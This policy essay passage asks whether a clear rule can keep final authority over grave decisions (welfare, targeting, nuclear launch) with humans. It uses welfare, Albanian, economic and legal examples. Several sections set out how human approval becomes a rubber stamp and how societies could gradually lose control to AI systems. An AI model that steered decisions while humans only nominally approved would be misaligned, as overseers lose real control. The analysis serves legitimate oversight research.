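No candidate passes every test. The approval requirement is the only one that both stands out and gives a plain yes or no, but it is the worst at tracking what people care about. Baum and Laux concede this. They call someone a *human overseer* only if she is prepared and able to monitor a system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks it creates. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer.

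European data-protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to require a human in the chain. The EU's AI Act instead requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and Baum and Laux argue that this can give stronger protection. They think an attentive person who can stop a system may protect people better than a careless one who must approve each decision.

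### One benefit refusal under six rules

Suppose a man applies to the welfare office for disability benefit. The software recommends refusing him because it has added the wages of his brother, who lives at the same address, to his income. Anyone who read the file properly would see the mistake within a few minutes.

Under an approval requirement, the refusal takes effect only if the officer approves it. If she reads the file, she can correct the mistake. If she has a hundred files to clear that day and just clicks "approve", the man is refused even though the office has followed the rule. The rule also protects him less than someone who already receives benefits, because that person keeps getting paid until the officer approves a stop, while he gets nothing until she acts on his case.

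With a veto window, the refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the official stops it. If it goes out, the applicant can't easily tell whether she read his file and agreed or never read it. The office can also shorten the window from a day to an hour, and later to ten minutes, without changing the kind of rule it uses.

If the office publishes a list of decisions that only humans may make, and refusing disability benefit is on it, the man knows that a human should decide his case, but not what that human has to do. The office still needs to define that, and the most obvious definition is that a human must approve the decision. The list also gives the office a reason to relabel what it does. For example, the software could send his application back as "incomplete", which leaves him without the benefit but doesn't count as a refusal.

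The one-way rule would put his application in the officer's queue, and only she could refuse him. An office could go further than Nowak proposes and let the software grant the clear cases by itself. Suppose the office receives 100 applications a day and the software can grant 70. An officer with five hours for files would then have ten minutes for each of the other 30, instead of three minutes for each of the 100. That would probably be enough time to notice the brother's wages. But the software would also grant some claims that she would rightly have refused.

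A queue can still harm the man without anyone rejecting him. If the software ranks his application last and new ones keep arriving above it, the officer may never reach it. The danger is greater where money is short, as in humanitarian aid, because a household that ranks too low can go without help. Nowak reports that a programme in Togo, which used mobile-phone data to rank households by poverty, missed 53 per cent of eligible households. An office could reduce the problem by setting a deadline for an officer to read every file.

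If the office bans AI from benefit decisions, the officer works from the papers alone. A software error about the wages can't mislead her, though she may make the same mistake herself. She loses any program that could have checked her sums or warned her that a refusal looked wrong. The office would have to decide whether a spreadsheet formula or a translation tool counts as AI. An inspector who searched the office's computers wouldn't find out if the officer had asked a chatbot on her own phone.

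A natural-person rule would help the man by giving him the name of someone to complain to, and he can check for it in the letter. But if the rule requires only a name, the software could refuse him overnight and print her name at the bottom.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come close to testing the natural-person rule in court. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services website, as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with a role in public contracts. Many foreign news reports called it the world's first AI minister.

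President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella, according to the Bulgarian news report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър*. The decrees that appointed Prime Minister Rama and his cabinet instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down those clauses. The court refused by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian report on the judgment, the judges found no sign in the decrees that Diella had joined the Council of Ministers, and described it as a platform without legal personality, unable to act independently. They also held that the clauses were not general rules they could review and that the members had no standing to bring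 a dispute over powers, so the court never examined the merits.

The judges said that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), they added that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister must be a natural person who carries political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

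The majority and the dissenters agreed that a program cannot be a minister, but disagreed about how to treat a government that called one a minister. As quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the majority's judgment holds that the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to Diella because it is not a person. Yet the Council of Ministers' website, as reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, presented Diella as minister of state. The odd result is that the rules could keep an ineligible human out of office but gave the court no way to object to a program with a minister's title.

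The case is good evidence that the natural-person rule stands out, since even the judges who upheld the decrees relied on it. It is weaker evidence that the rule is easy to apply, because the court's answer came more than a year after the decrees. That answer also has little bearing on who judges the bids for a public contract.

A year after the announcement, Diella's role in those contracts was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency said that the project was "still in development" and that officials had barely finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Rama was responsible for setting up and running the system, but the same report found that no individual had been named as legally responsible for its decisions. Prosecutors were investigating the agency that built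 and runs Diella over allegedly rigged tenders, though nothing suggested that anyone had used the platform to rig them.

When Rama presented a new procurement system, he promised that technology would support every step while humans made the decisions. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency, records that he also said Diella would oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Under such a system, an official could satisfy a natural-person rule by signing every contract, even if she always followed the software's evaluation. *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, which would give outsiders more information than a signature would.

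### Putting the candidates together

A government could combine these rules. It could say, for example, that no machine may have anyone killed, jailed or refused help until a named human has approved it in that person's case. This would include a short list of grave matters, an approval requirement and a natural-person rule. It would also keep Nowak's idea that a machine should have more freedom to help people than to harm them.

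The combined rule fits into one sentence and closes several gaps in the separate rules. The words "in that person's case" exclude clicking "approve all", and the rule now specifies what counts as a human decision, which the list alone left open. But it is more complicated than "no gas", and two hostile governments would be unlikely to arrive at the same list without talking. They would have to negotiate it, and then resist requests to remove a matter from the list whenever the machine seemed to be doing better than the officials.

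## The case that graded assistance leaves no line to defend

Suppose a government adopted the combined rule and everyone obeyed it, so that a named human approved every grave decision about a person, one case at a time. People who think graded assistance leaves no line to defend claim that the machine could still come to make the decisions, even with a human approving each one.

Economists had already described something similar among humans. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) observes that top executives may dominate the board meant to control them, and often *rubber-stamp* their own divisions' projects. To rubber-stamp a recommendation is to approve it without checking it closely enough to notice when it is wrong. The paper's model shows how this can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest.

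### Who decides when the boss doesn't know

The model has two players: a *principal*, who has the right to decide, and an *agent*, who investigates the options and proposes one. Here the welfare officer can be the principal and her software the agent. Suppose she must choose a training course for a claimant from a long list. One course would help him most, and some would leave him worse off than no course at all. Until somebody investigates his case, the courses all look alike.

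The officer finds out which course is best with probability *E*, and the software finds the course it would propose with probability *e*. The *congruence* of their interests is *α*. In the simplest version of the model, *α* is the probability that the agent's favourite option is also the principal's. Otherwise, the principal neither gains nor loses from the agent's favourite. Software has no interests of its own, so its congruence with the officer depends on what it was built to maximise. If it picks the course that claimants are most likely to finish, but the officer wants them to find work, the two choices will sometimes differ.

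If the officer knows the case, she picks the course she thinks best, whatever the software proposes. If she doesn't know it and the software has a proposal, she accepts, because the proposal gives the claimant the best course with probability *α* and otherwise leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. Picking a course blindly is on average worse than doing nothing because some courses are so bad. In Aghion and Tirole's words, a poorly informed principal "optimally rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal".

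The software's proposal therefore settles a case when the officer doesn't know the answer and the software has one, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If she knows the answer with probability 0.9 and the software has one with probability 0.5, its proposal settles 5 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.5). If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, it settles 85.5 per cent (0.9 × 0.95). She has the same formal authority to reject any proposal in both examples.

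The model also lets us calculate how much the approval requirement achieves. If each office gave the software the last word, with *E* and *e* unchanged, the result would differ only where the office and the software both had the relevant information and would choose different courses. The probability of this is *E* × *e* × (1 − *α*). The table assumes an *α* of 0.8.

| Share of cases | Officer 0.9, software 0.5 | Officer 0.1, software 0.95 |
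|---|---|---|
| The officer's own knowledge settles it | 90% | 10% |
| The software's proposal settles it | 5% | 85.5% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 5% | 4.5% |
| The course would change if the software had the last word | 9% | 1.9% |

Out of 1,000 claimants, the approval requirement changes what happens to 90 in the first office but only 19 in the second, where most of the protection is gone.

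### Deferring can be the right thing to do

The officer in the second office is hard to blame for deferring to the software. About 78 claimants in 100 get the best course because she defers, and only 10 would if she refused every proposal she hadn't checked. In the first office 94 do, but better software could close the gap. If the software had a proposal in 99 per cent of cases and its choice matched hers 97 per cent of the time, about 96 claimants in 100 would get the best course, although she would still look into only 10 of the cases herself.

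Philosophers have a similar argument about belief, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the "track-record" argument. If an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you will do best by replacing your own reasons with its verdict. Suppose the officer gets 80 per cent of cases right and the software 95 per cent. If each case has two possible answers and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the software will be right in 19 of those. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, her accuracy stays at 80 per cent. If she always follows it, her accuracy rises to 95 per cent, whether or not she forms a view of her own.

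Lange rejects complete replacement. He worries that people will assume a successful and opaque system has already taken account of what they know. He would have the officer treat its output as one reason among others, and hold back from deferring in four situations:

- The case lies outside the area in which somebody has tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
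- A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees.
- She has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Otherwise, he thinks she should defer to the machine. This is sensible advice, but even an officer who followed it perfectly would let the machine settle most ordinary cases. She would also have to look at a file to find out whether it was an exception. If the taboo applied whenever real authority moved to a machine, some officials would therefore break it while doing their jobs well.

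Aghion and Tirole's model also suggests why *E* might fall even if nobody orders officers to study fewer files. Studying one more file raises that claimant's chance of getting the best course from *α* × *e* to 1. Studying 100 more files would improve the result for 60 claimants with the weaker software, 24 with *e* at 0.95, and about 4 with the best software. An officer with too much to do would reasonably spend her time on something else.

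Two further causes in their model are overload and urgency. A principal with many subordinates knows less about each one's work, and a principal who has to decide quickly checks less. If her interests and a subordinate's agree closely enough, she approves "without even checking". They also find that the best-run organisations are always somewhat overloaded, because subordinates work harder on proposals when the principal is too busy to overrule them. That result doesn't carry over to machines, since software doesn't put in less effort when an officer rejects its work, but an office might still overload its officers to save money.

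In a footnote that limits the whole argument, Aghion and Tirole point out that the principal becomes powerless only because they assumed the agent's proposal never harms her. If some proposals would harm her and the agent can prove which ones, even an ignorant principal can use her right to refuse. She withholds approval until the agent proves that the proposal isn't harmful.

This limit matters for a taboo, which would cover the decisions where a wrong proposal does terrible harm. A commander who knows nothing about a target can usually decline to strike it, and can demand evidence first. So the right to say no is worth more in the most serious cases than in choosing a training course. But using that right takes time and evidence that a human can verify, and waiting has to be safe. A president who has just heard that missiles are on their way may not believe that it is.

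### What happens before the launch order

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, describes a nuclear launch as the end of a long process rather than the single dramatic choice by a head of state that people usually picture. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions, set out below with invented examples of how software might help with each.

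| Function | What it covers | Possible assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Predicting which submarines will be ready |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for using the weapons | Drafting and comparing strike options |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets and world events | Classifying a flash of heat as a launch |
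| Decision-making | Assessing, reviewing and consulting on whether to use the weapons | Summarising the evidence and ranking the options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Sending orders to the units |

A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons would clearly cover force direction but only part of decision-making, because doctrine describes that function as assessment, review and consultation, which are mostly advice.

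Suppose a satellite picks up a flash of heat and software classifies it as a missile. Officers pass the warning to the president, together with options that planners drafted months earlier with a program's help. She can choose only from those options. Another program ranks them, and because checking the warning took several minutes, she has four left, which is enough time to read only the first two. She picks the first. No machine has launched anything, and her government can truthfully say that a human made the decision.

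*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI in companies, also argues that when a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them, "it can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off". An informed president could reject all the options, but she would first have to know what was missing from them.

Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought indirect use was "all but certain", because so many ordinary systems feed information into the nuclear ones. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, not counting the conventional sensors and intelligence networks around them. An analyst might use a language model on a question that has nothing to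 do with nuclear weapons, and her conclusions might later be used in a nuclear assessment. Leaders might never learn that AI had shaped what they knew. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

He still sees some value in the narrow line. He supports the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and he calls automated launch authority "relatively easy to proscribe". But he thinks the agreement draws attention away from the harder problem. Some nuclear pledges mention actions that inform a decision as well as those that execute it, but that wording doesn't settle how much a machine may do to inform the decision.

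### Extending human control to advice

One response is to demand human control over the advice as well. Campaigners and diplomats have long asked for *meaningful human control* over autonomous weapons, to rule out cases where a human is present but has no real chance to judge. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, extend the demand to military decision support, where a human already has the power to accept, change or reject the machine's proposals.

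Amoroso and his co-authors start from a condition the International Committee of the Red Cross set for autonomous weapons in 2021, that humans must be able to assess whether a weapon will attack only legitimate military targets and to intervene if it won't. For decision support, they propose that humans must be able to check whether the machine's reports are true, form a considered view of its recommendations, judge what would happen if they acted on them, and filter the advice. They want the human to catch the machine's mistakes. Without the time and means to do that, she provides only a "procedural façade of control".

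Amoroso and his co-authors distinguish two reasons why time may run short. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI hope that faster detection will give leaders more of those minutes. But a system with an excellent record can still be wrong about a particular warning, so somebody has to check it. If a system scanned the sky once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million scans, it would still produce one about every two years. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that no human would, and often can't show why they reached a result. Checking a warning may therefore take more time than the software saved.

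In other cases, the shortage of time comes from superiors rather than from a missile's flight time. Amoroso and his co-authors discuss press reports, based on anonymous Israeli sources, about software that proposed bombing targets in Gaza. According to one source, the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sources also complained that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superiors lowered *E* by raising the workload, then gave people a further reason to approve targets.

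In the opinion piece *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) argues more bluntly that someone who must approve a thousand targeting recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them. Over a twelve-hour shift, that person would have about 43 seconds for each. The arithmetic shows that an approval requirement can remain in place even when few people could review the recommendations properly, though how people behave under such pressure has to be measured.

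Amoroso and colleagues recommend that designers make systems slow people down before grave decisions and warn them when they may be relying on the machine too much. They also recommend that armed forces say who is responsible at each stage, and that training teach people to doubt the output as well as to operate the software. They would prefer a treaty that requires all this, but without one, states could write it into their own military manuals.

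The extended demand matches people's concerns much better than a bare approval requirement does. But it is a standard, like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". Two inspectors could watch the same officer for a day and disagree about whether she was in a position to form what Amoroso and his co-authors call "pondered and well-informed judgments". A requirement that covers the machine's influence on earlier stages seems to lose the plain yes-or-no test that made the approval requirement attractive.

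### Losing influence without a decisive step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. If machines did most of the work, every state might come to resemble these oil states.

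On this account, humanity could lose its influence through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", even if nobody plans it and no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Governments fear falling behind other governments. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of the money on weakening the rules meant to restrain them. Elections may continue, but with politicians who "ostensibly" decide while relying on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

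Kulveit and his co-authors consider rules that require human oversight, and cultural norms against relying too much on machines. They expect these to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more benefit people forgo under a rule, the more they gain by getting round it. They don't identify the thresholds beyond which human influence is badly compromised. They base their forecast on incentives and don't show that the whole process is under way. But a taboo would need to resist the kind of pressure they describe.

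*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies ways AI could cause a catastrophe, describes gradual loss of control as "not caused by a single agent leading to a single defining event". The lack of such an event is a serious problem for a taboo. The welfare office example shows why on a small scale, using invented numbers for five years.

| Year | What changed | Officer informed (*E*) | Software informed (*e*) | Software's proposal settles |
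|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software suggests courses in simple cases | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 2 | It also summarises the files | 0.7 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 3 | A colleague leaves and nobody replaces her | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35% |
| 4 | An update makes the software more accurate | 0.3 | 0.85 | 59.5% |
| 5 | The office sets a daily target | 0.1 | 0.95 | 85.5% |

The software's share passes one half between the third year and the fourth. Nobody in the office would know, because nobody records *E*. The officer approved every course in all five years, so she never broke the approval rule.

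People usually condemn a particular person or government for a particular act. After Hiroshima they could name the day, the government and the bomb. A critic of the welfare office would have to choose among a manager who saved money, an engineer who improved a program and an officer who accepted good advice. Each could truthfully say that the office had worked in almost the same way the year before. The critic might fairly object to the trend, but that would not give friends and colleagues anyone to shun.

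Outcry over violations helps a taboo survive them. But people can lose real authority to an AI without any visible violation, and then no event provokes an outcry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that writers on gradual disempowerment underestimate how people react. He argues that people organise and act on their own interpretation of a change. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička suggests that when companies lay off workers, the public's beliefs about the cause may matter more than whether AI was responsible.

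This is a good reply to the view that people can only condemn a sudden event. Labourers could see a threshing machine and blame it for their low wages, though it was not an event. Protesters today could target a company or a contract in the same way. Still, Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived. The machine-breakers also knew what they had lost, whereas a claimant whose course was chosen by software may not feel he has lost anything, especially if the course is better than the one the officer would have picked.

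A scandal might supply the missing event. Suppose a commander approved an attack without reading the evidence, and the attack killed a family. But people might well conclude that the commander was careless and the approval rule was sound, and leave in place the workload that made him careless.

### Cutting a continuum anyway

People can draw a line even when the underlying differences are a matter of degree. Children mature gradually, but legislators still set an age of majority, after which people may sign contracts for themselves. The age is somewhat arbitrary and varies by country, but a shopkeeper or an election official can apply it without having to define maturity. Governments could likewise agree to allow any amount of help from machines, as long as a human approves the final act.

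Aghion and Tirole's model gives this reply some support. In one arrangement they consider, the agent may start without permission and the principal can stop him only at a cost, so she intervenes only when the harm she would prevent is greater than that cost. If he needs her approval first, she overrules him whenever she knows of something better. An approval requirement and a veto window can therefore lead to different results, even when most approvals are routine. An officer who keeps the right to approve can also regain real authority by finding time to read the files, without being given new powers.

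But an age of majority has advantages that an approval requirement lacks. Nobody can bring a birthday forward, and twenty-year-olds remain more mature than ten-year-olds however many laws use age as a test. An officer's signature used to be fairly good evidence that she had worked through the case, because there was often no other way to produce a decision. Now that software can produce one, her signature is weaker evidence, and the office can weaken it further by giving her more cases without changing the approval step.

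To draw the line at real authority, lawmakers would have to measure it. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but warn that agents stop proposing what they expect their principals to reject. Software trained on the officer's past decisions would create a similar problem. If she overruled it once in a thousand cases, it might have learned her judgement well, or she might have stopped reading.

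A simpler option is to regulate working conditions. A law could say that no officer may approve more than 30 cases a day, or that she must see the evidence before she sees the recommendation. The limit of 30 would be arbitrary in the same way as eighteen, and an inspector could check it. The limit would give her time to notice a mistake in the file, but it wouldn't help her notice a fact that the software had left out.

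A parliament can choose such a number and courts can enforce it, but two hostile governments would have to negotiate it. People also probably wouldn't feel strongly about the number. Few are horrified when a shopkeeper sells a beer to someone a week under the legal age, and few would probably be horrified by an officer who approved a thirty-first file.

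## The case that a taboo can do without a bright line

A practice can horrify people who don't know exactly where it begins. Most people condemn torture, but few could say how much pain an interrogator must cause before it counts as torture. If the ban on torture works anyway, a taboo on machine decisions might not need an exact measure of how much human attention is enough. Some writers also think an exact measure would do harm, because it would show officials how little attention they could get away with.

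### People who ask how far they can go

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made this case about torture in *Torture and Positive Law* (Waldron, 2004), a lecture published in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2005. American guards had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and government lawyers had written memos that narrowed the legal meaning of torture. Waldron tried to explain why he found something "creepy" in this search for a precise definition, even though lawyers usually regard precision as a virtue.

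Waldron starts with the usual reason for making laws precise. If a law is vague, people who are afraid of breaking it will avoid things it allows. A taxpayer has a legitimate interest in paying as little as the law permits, so she needs to know which expenses she can deduct. A driver needs to know how fast he may go. But Waldron writes that "there are some scales one really shouldn't be on," and imagines a husband who wants to push his wife around a bit and asks exactly how far he can go before it counts as domestic violence. The husband has no legitimate interest in an answer, because he shouldn't be pushing her at all.

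The ban on torture applies primarily to states, and Waldron denies that states are free, as citizens are, to do whatever the law doesn't expressly forbid. Individual interrogators can go to prison for torture, so they have a better claim to a clear warning. But an interrogator who sets dogs on a prisoner knows he is taking a huge risk, so he can't fairly complain that a charge of torture took him by surprise.

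One objection is that all interrogation puts pressure on people, so every interrogator is somewhere on a scale that ends in torture. The law professor Alan Dershowitz, who had raised the idea of judges authorising torture by warrant, pointed out that courts already jail witnesses who refuse to testify, and said that jail can cause more pain than some kinds of torture. Waldron replies that jail works because the witness doesn't want to be there, whereas torture uses pain to break his will. Similarly, an interrogator who fails to offer a comfortable chair is not on the same scale as one who picks a chair because sitting in it is agony.

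Waldron objects to measuring a threshold partway along a scale of cruelty, but this reply depends on a fairly clear difference in kind between being on the scale and staying off it. An official who stays off it is keeping to a limit much like Schelling's "no gas". Waldron's argument therefore gives only modest support to a taboo with no line, and more to a line that excludes a whole practice so that nobody has to argue over degrees. His line is harder to observe than Schelling's, because it depends on why the interrogator chose the chair.

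Waldron calls the ban on torture a *legal archetype*, a rule that stands for a wider commitment to keeping law apart from brutality. *Pain and Powerlessness* quotes him as saying that such a rule has a significance beyond what it immediately requires. Lawyers who narrow the ban therefore also damage that wider commitment. Osiel (2012), in *Is Torture Uniquely Degrading?*, agrees that existing law never permits torture, but finds it odd that Waldron rests his case entirely on the theories of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A taboo probably needs less theory, since people only have to share a sense of what the ban stands for.

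A ban on letting machines decide whom to kill could also stand for a moral principle. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) that humans must be involved on one side of a war so that they recognise the humanity of people on the other. He imagines an armed drone, programmed to obey the laws of war, that follows enemy fighters through a city. It fires when they turn into a quieter street, and kills several bystanders. The strike may well be lawful, but there were no civilians one block further on, and a human might have waited.

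Waldron's distinction between the driver and the husband is harder to apply to AI. The welfare officer is allowed to use software, so she can reasonably ask how much she may rely on it, as a driver asks about the speed limit. A manager who asks how few seconds she must spend on a file before her approval counts sounds more like the husband. Yet both are asking how much a person may rely on the software, even though the officer puts it in terms of help and the manager in terms of neglect.

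### How government lawyers redefined "severe pain"

Critics of Waldron can reply that vague wording made the lawyers' work possible. US law defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering", but doesn't define "severe". In August 2002 Jay Bybee, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, signed a memo for the White House that defined it.

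The memo borrowed from laws on health benefits, which mention severe pain as a possible symptom of a medical emergency. Under those laws, a condition is an emergency if leaving it untreated could seriously endanger the patient's health or damage an organ. From this, the memo concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure.

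Waldron rebuts the memo's reasoning. The health laws define an emergency, not severe pain. They also concern what may happen to an untreated patient, whereas the memo used organ failure to measure pain. But the memo stood for about two years, until it became public and the administration repudiated it. By then a Pentagon working group had copied large parts of it into a report on interrogation. The Justice Department issued a replacement on 30 December 2004, according to *"Torture Lite," "Full Bodied" Torture, and the Insulation of Legal Conscience*.

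A list of forbidden techniques would have been harder to reinterpret, though interrogators could have looked for a technique that wasn't on it. But the episode doesn't clearly favour precision, because Bybee was himself trying to draw a precise line, and he drew it so far out that it permitted most deliberate cruelty. He was able to do this because the wording was vague, and the demand for an exact threshold gave him a respectable justification.

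The exact edge of "torture" mattered so much because Bybee thought that interrogators could go right up to it, but it mattered less in Europe. In the 1970s the European Court of Human Rights considered five techniques that Britain had used on prisoners in Northern Ireland: hooding, white noise, stress positions, sleep deprivation and severe limits on food and water. The judges decided that these were inhuman and degrading but not torture. Britain still could not use them, because the European Convention bans both kinds of treatment absolutely. The United States had accepted an international ban on inhuman treatment only to the extent that its own constitution already prohibited it, so its officials had a reason to ask where torture began.

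In a footnote, Waldron suggests reading the European ban as a rule with a standard around it, like a numerical speed limit combined with a duty never to drive unreasonably fast. A driver who does 70 in thick fog breaches that duty even if the speed limit allows it. A taboo on machine decisions could work this way. The rule would be that no one may be killed until a named human approves, and the standard would be that approving without a real chance to judge is also wrong. The manager who wanted to know the minimum number of seconds per file would get no answer, but a government that let a machine kill without approval would still have broken a plain rule. This is probably a better design than either the rule or the standard alone.

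People can judge clear cases even when they are unsure about borderline ones. Kanstroom's *On Waterboarding* argues that waterboarding, in which interrogators make a prisoner feel that he is drowning, was clearly illegal under existing law, even though the precise definition of torture was uncertain. But US Attorney General Michael Mukasey declined to call it illegal or to investigate its past use. Kanstroom thinks this equivocation kept open the possibility that torture was lawful. Ordinary people could still condemn waterboarding, but they couldn't open an investigation.

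A vague ban can also grow too wide. Waldron quotes the law professor Marcy Strauss, who worries that if almost anything can count as torture, the word will stop shocking people. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a dissenting judge in the Northern Ireland case, asked what word would be left for tearing out someone's fingernails. Waldron thinks part of Strauss's worry is silly, since students who call a boring class torture don't confuse anyone. But her worry is reasonable for AI. If critics say "the machine decided" whenever an officer has glanced at a risk score, they will have trouble getting attention when a machine does decide alone.

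### When a standard costs less than a rule

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow points out in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) that rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to predict how a judge will rule and the judge then has to work out the answer.

Whether a rule or a standard takes less work overall depends on how many cases it will cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army needs 1,000 hours to write a rule on approving targets, but only 100 to write a standard. Reviewing a strike afterwards takes one hour under the rule and four under the standard. The rule saves three hours a case, so it makes up the extra 900 hours after 300 cases. The table assumes that the army reviews 200 strikes a year for five years.

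| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| The software stays the same | 2,000 hours | 4,100 hours |
| New software makes the rule obsolete every year | 6,000 hours | 4,100 hours |

If conditions are stable, the rule costs about half as much as a standard. But if the army has to rewrite it every year, each version covers only 200 cases and saves less than it costs to write. The same would happen if the software never changed but the army used five very different kinds, each needing its own rule. This is the economic reason for preferring standards where conduct is varied or changes quickly, and both are true of military AI.

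However, Kaplow also distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is. The rule "Nobody is killed until a named human approves" is very simple and mentions no technology, so new software wouldn't make it obsolete. The need to rewrite rules as technology changes is therefore a good argument against detailed rules, such as a list of approved programs, but a poor one against a bright line.

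A simple rule gets some cases wrong. A cap of thirty files a day would stop the welfare officer from approving a thirty-first that was easy, and would let her approve thirty that were too complicated to judge in a day. A standard could avoid both mistakes if someone competent applied it.

Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily work out what it requires. An operator with a minute to spare can follow "one approval for each target", but she would struggle to work out what a tribunal would later consider appropriate. There may also be no tribunal. An army can review its own officers' decisions, but between rival governments, foreign officials and the public have to judge, and they seldom see the evidence. Kaplow's reasoning thus supports standards more strongly inside an institution than as the basis of a taboo between enemies.

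### Lines that people made

People who would accept a vague line for now can point out that the nuclear line was once vague too. Tannenwald and Schelling both argue that nuclear weapons remained a separate category largely because of what people came to expect of one another. A vague idea of human authority might become clearer in the same way.

Law also uses vague standards. Charlie Trumbull, a law professor whom DiNapoli quotes, notes that the laws of war already require "all feasible precautions", and that states can clarify such vague terms by how they later act. DiNapoli compares this with accident law, where judges ask what a "reasonable person" would have done and don't need a complete list of precautions.

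A norm of human authority could sharpen like this only if governments repeatedly refused to use machines that could have helped them, and gave the right reason. If a general turns down an autonomous weapon because it misses too often, he sets a precedent about accuracy, which will lapse when the weapon improves. He would have to say publicly that a machine shouldn't make the decision even if it is accurate, just as Johnson publicly counted nineteen years without nuclear use.

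When someone let a machine decide, people would have to condemn that act and not some related mistake. Blame can easily go elsewhere, as it did after the US destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker off Singapore in August 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. But according to a press report that DiNapoli cites, nobody responsible for developing or installing the system had faced any known consequences. After a bad strike, people could similarly blame only the operator who clicked.

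Later decisions would then have to follow the earlier ones. Suppose a government punished a commander whose staff had approved forty targets with one click, even though every target turned out to be lawful. If other armies banned the practice and their lawyers cited the case, the standard of "human judgment" would have produced a rule requiring at least one decision for each target.

The same process can weaken a line. If armies approve targets in batches for ten years and nobody objects, "human judgment" will come to include batch approval. The nuclear taboo had an advantage because it began with two bombings that everyone knew about, and anyone could count the years since. A taboo on giving AI final authority lacks that advantage, because nobody can tell when a machine last made a decision that a human should have made.

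### Two standards for weapons

Governments and campaigners have already proposed standards for human authority over weapons. The US Defense Department's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," comes from Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The department kept that wording when it revised the directive in 2023, and DiNapoli still relied on the 2023 text in 2026.

The directive supplements the phrase with more concrete duties. The department must test autonomous weapons rigorously under realistic conditions, build controls that trained operators can readily understand, and teach operators and commanders what each system can't do. It also defines a weapon as *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

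Systems that aren't weapons fall outside the directive, even if they help choose targets. At a 2020 demonstration, the department tried out a chain of three programs that the directive didn't cover. One combined data from many sources, another recognised threats and worked out their coordinates, and the last matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli finds that no public policy governs a tool for proposing targets unless the tool is part of a weapon.

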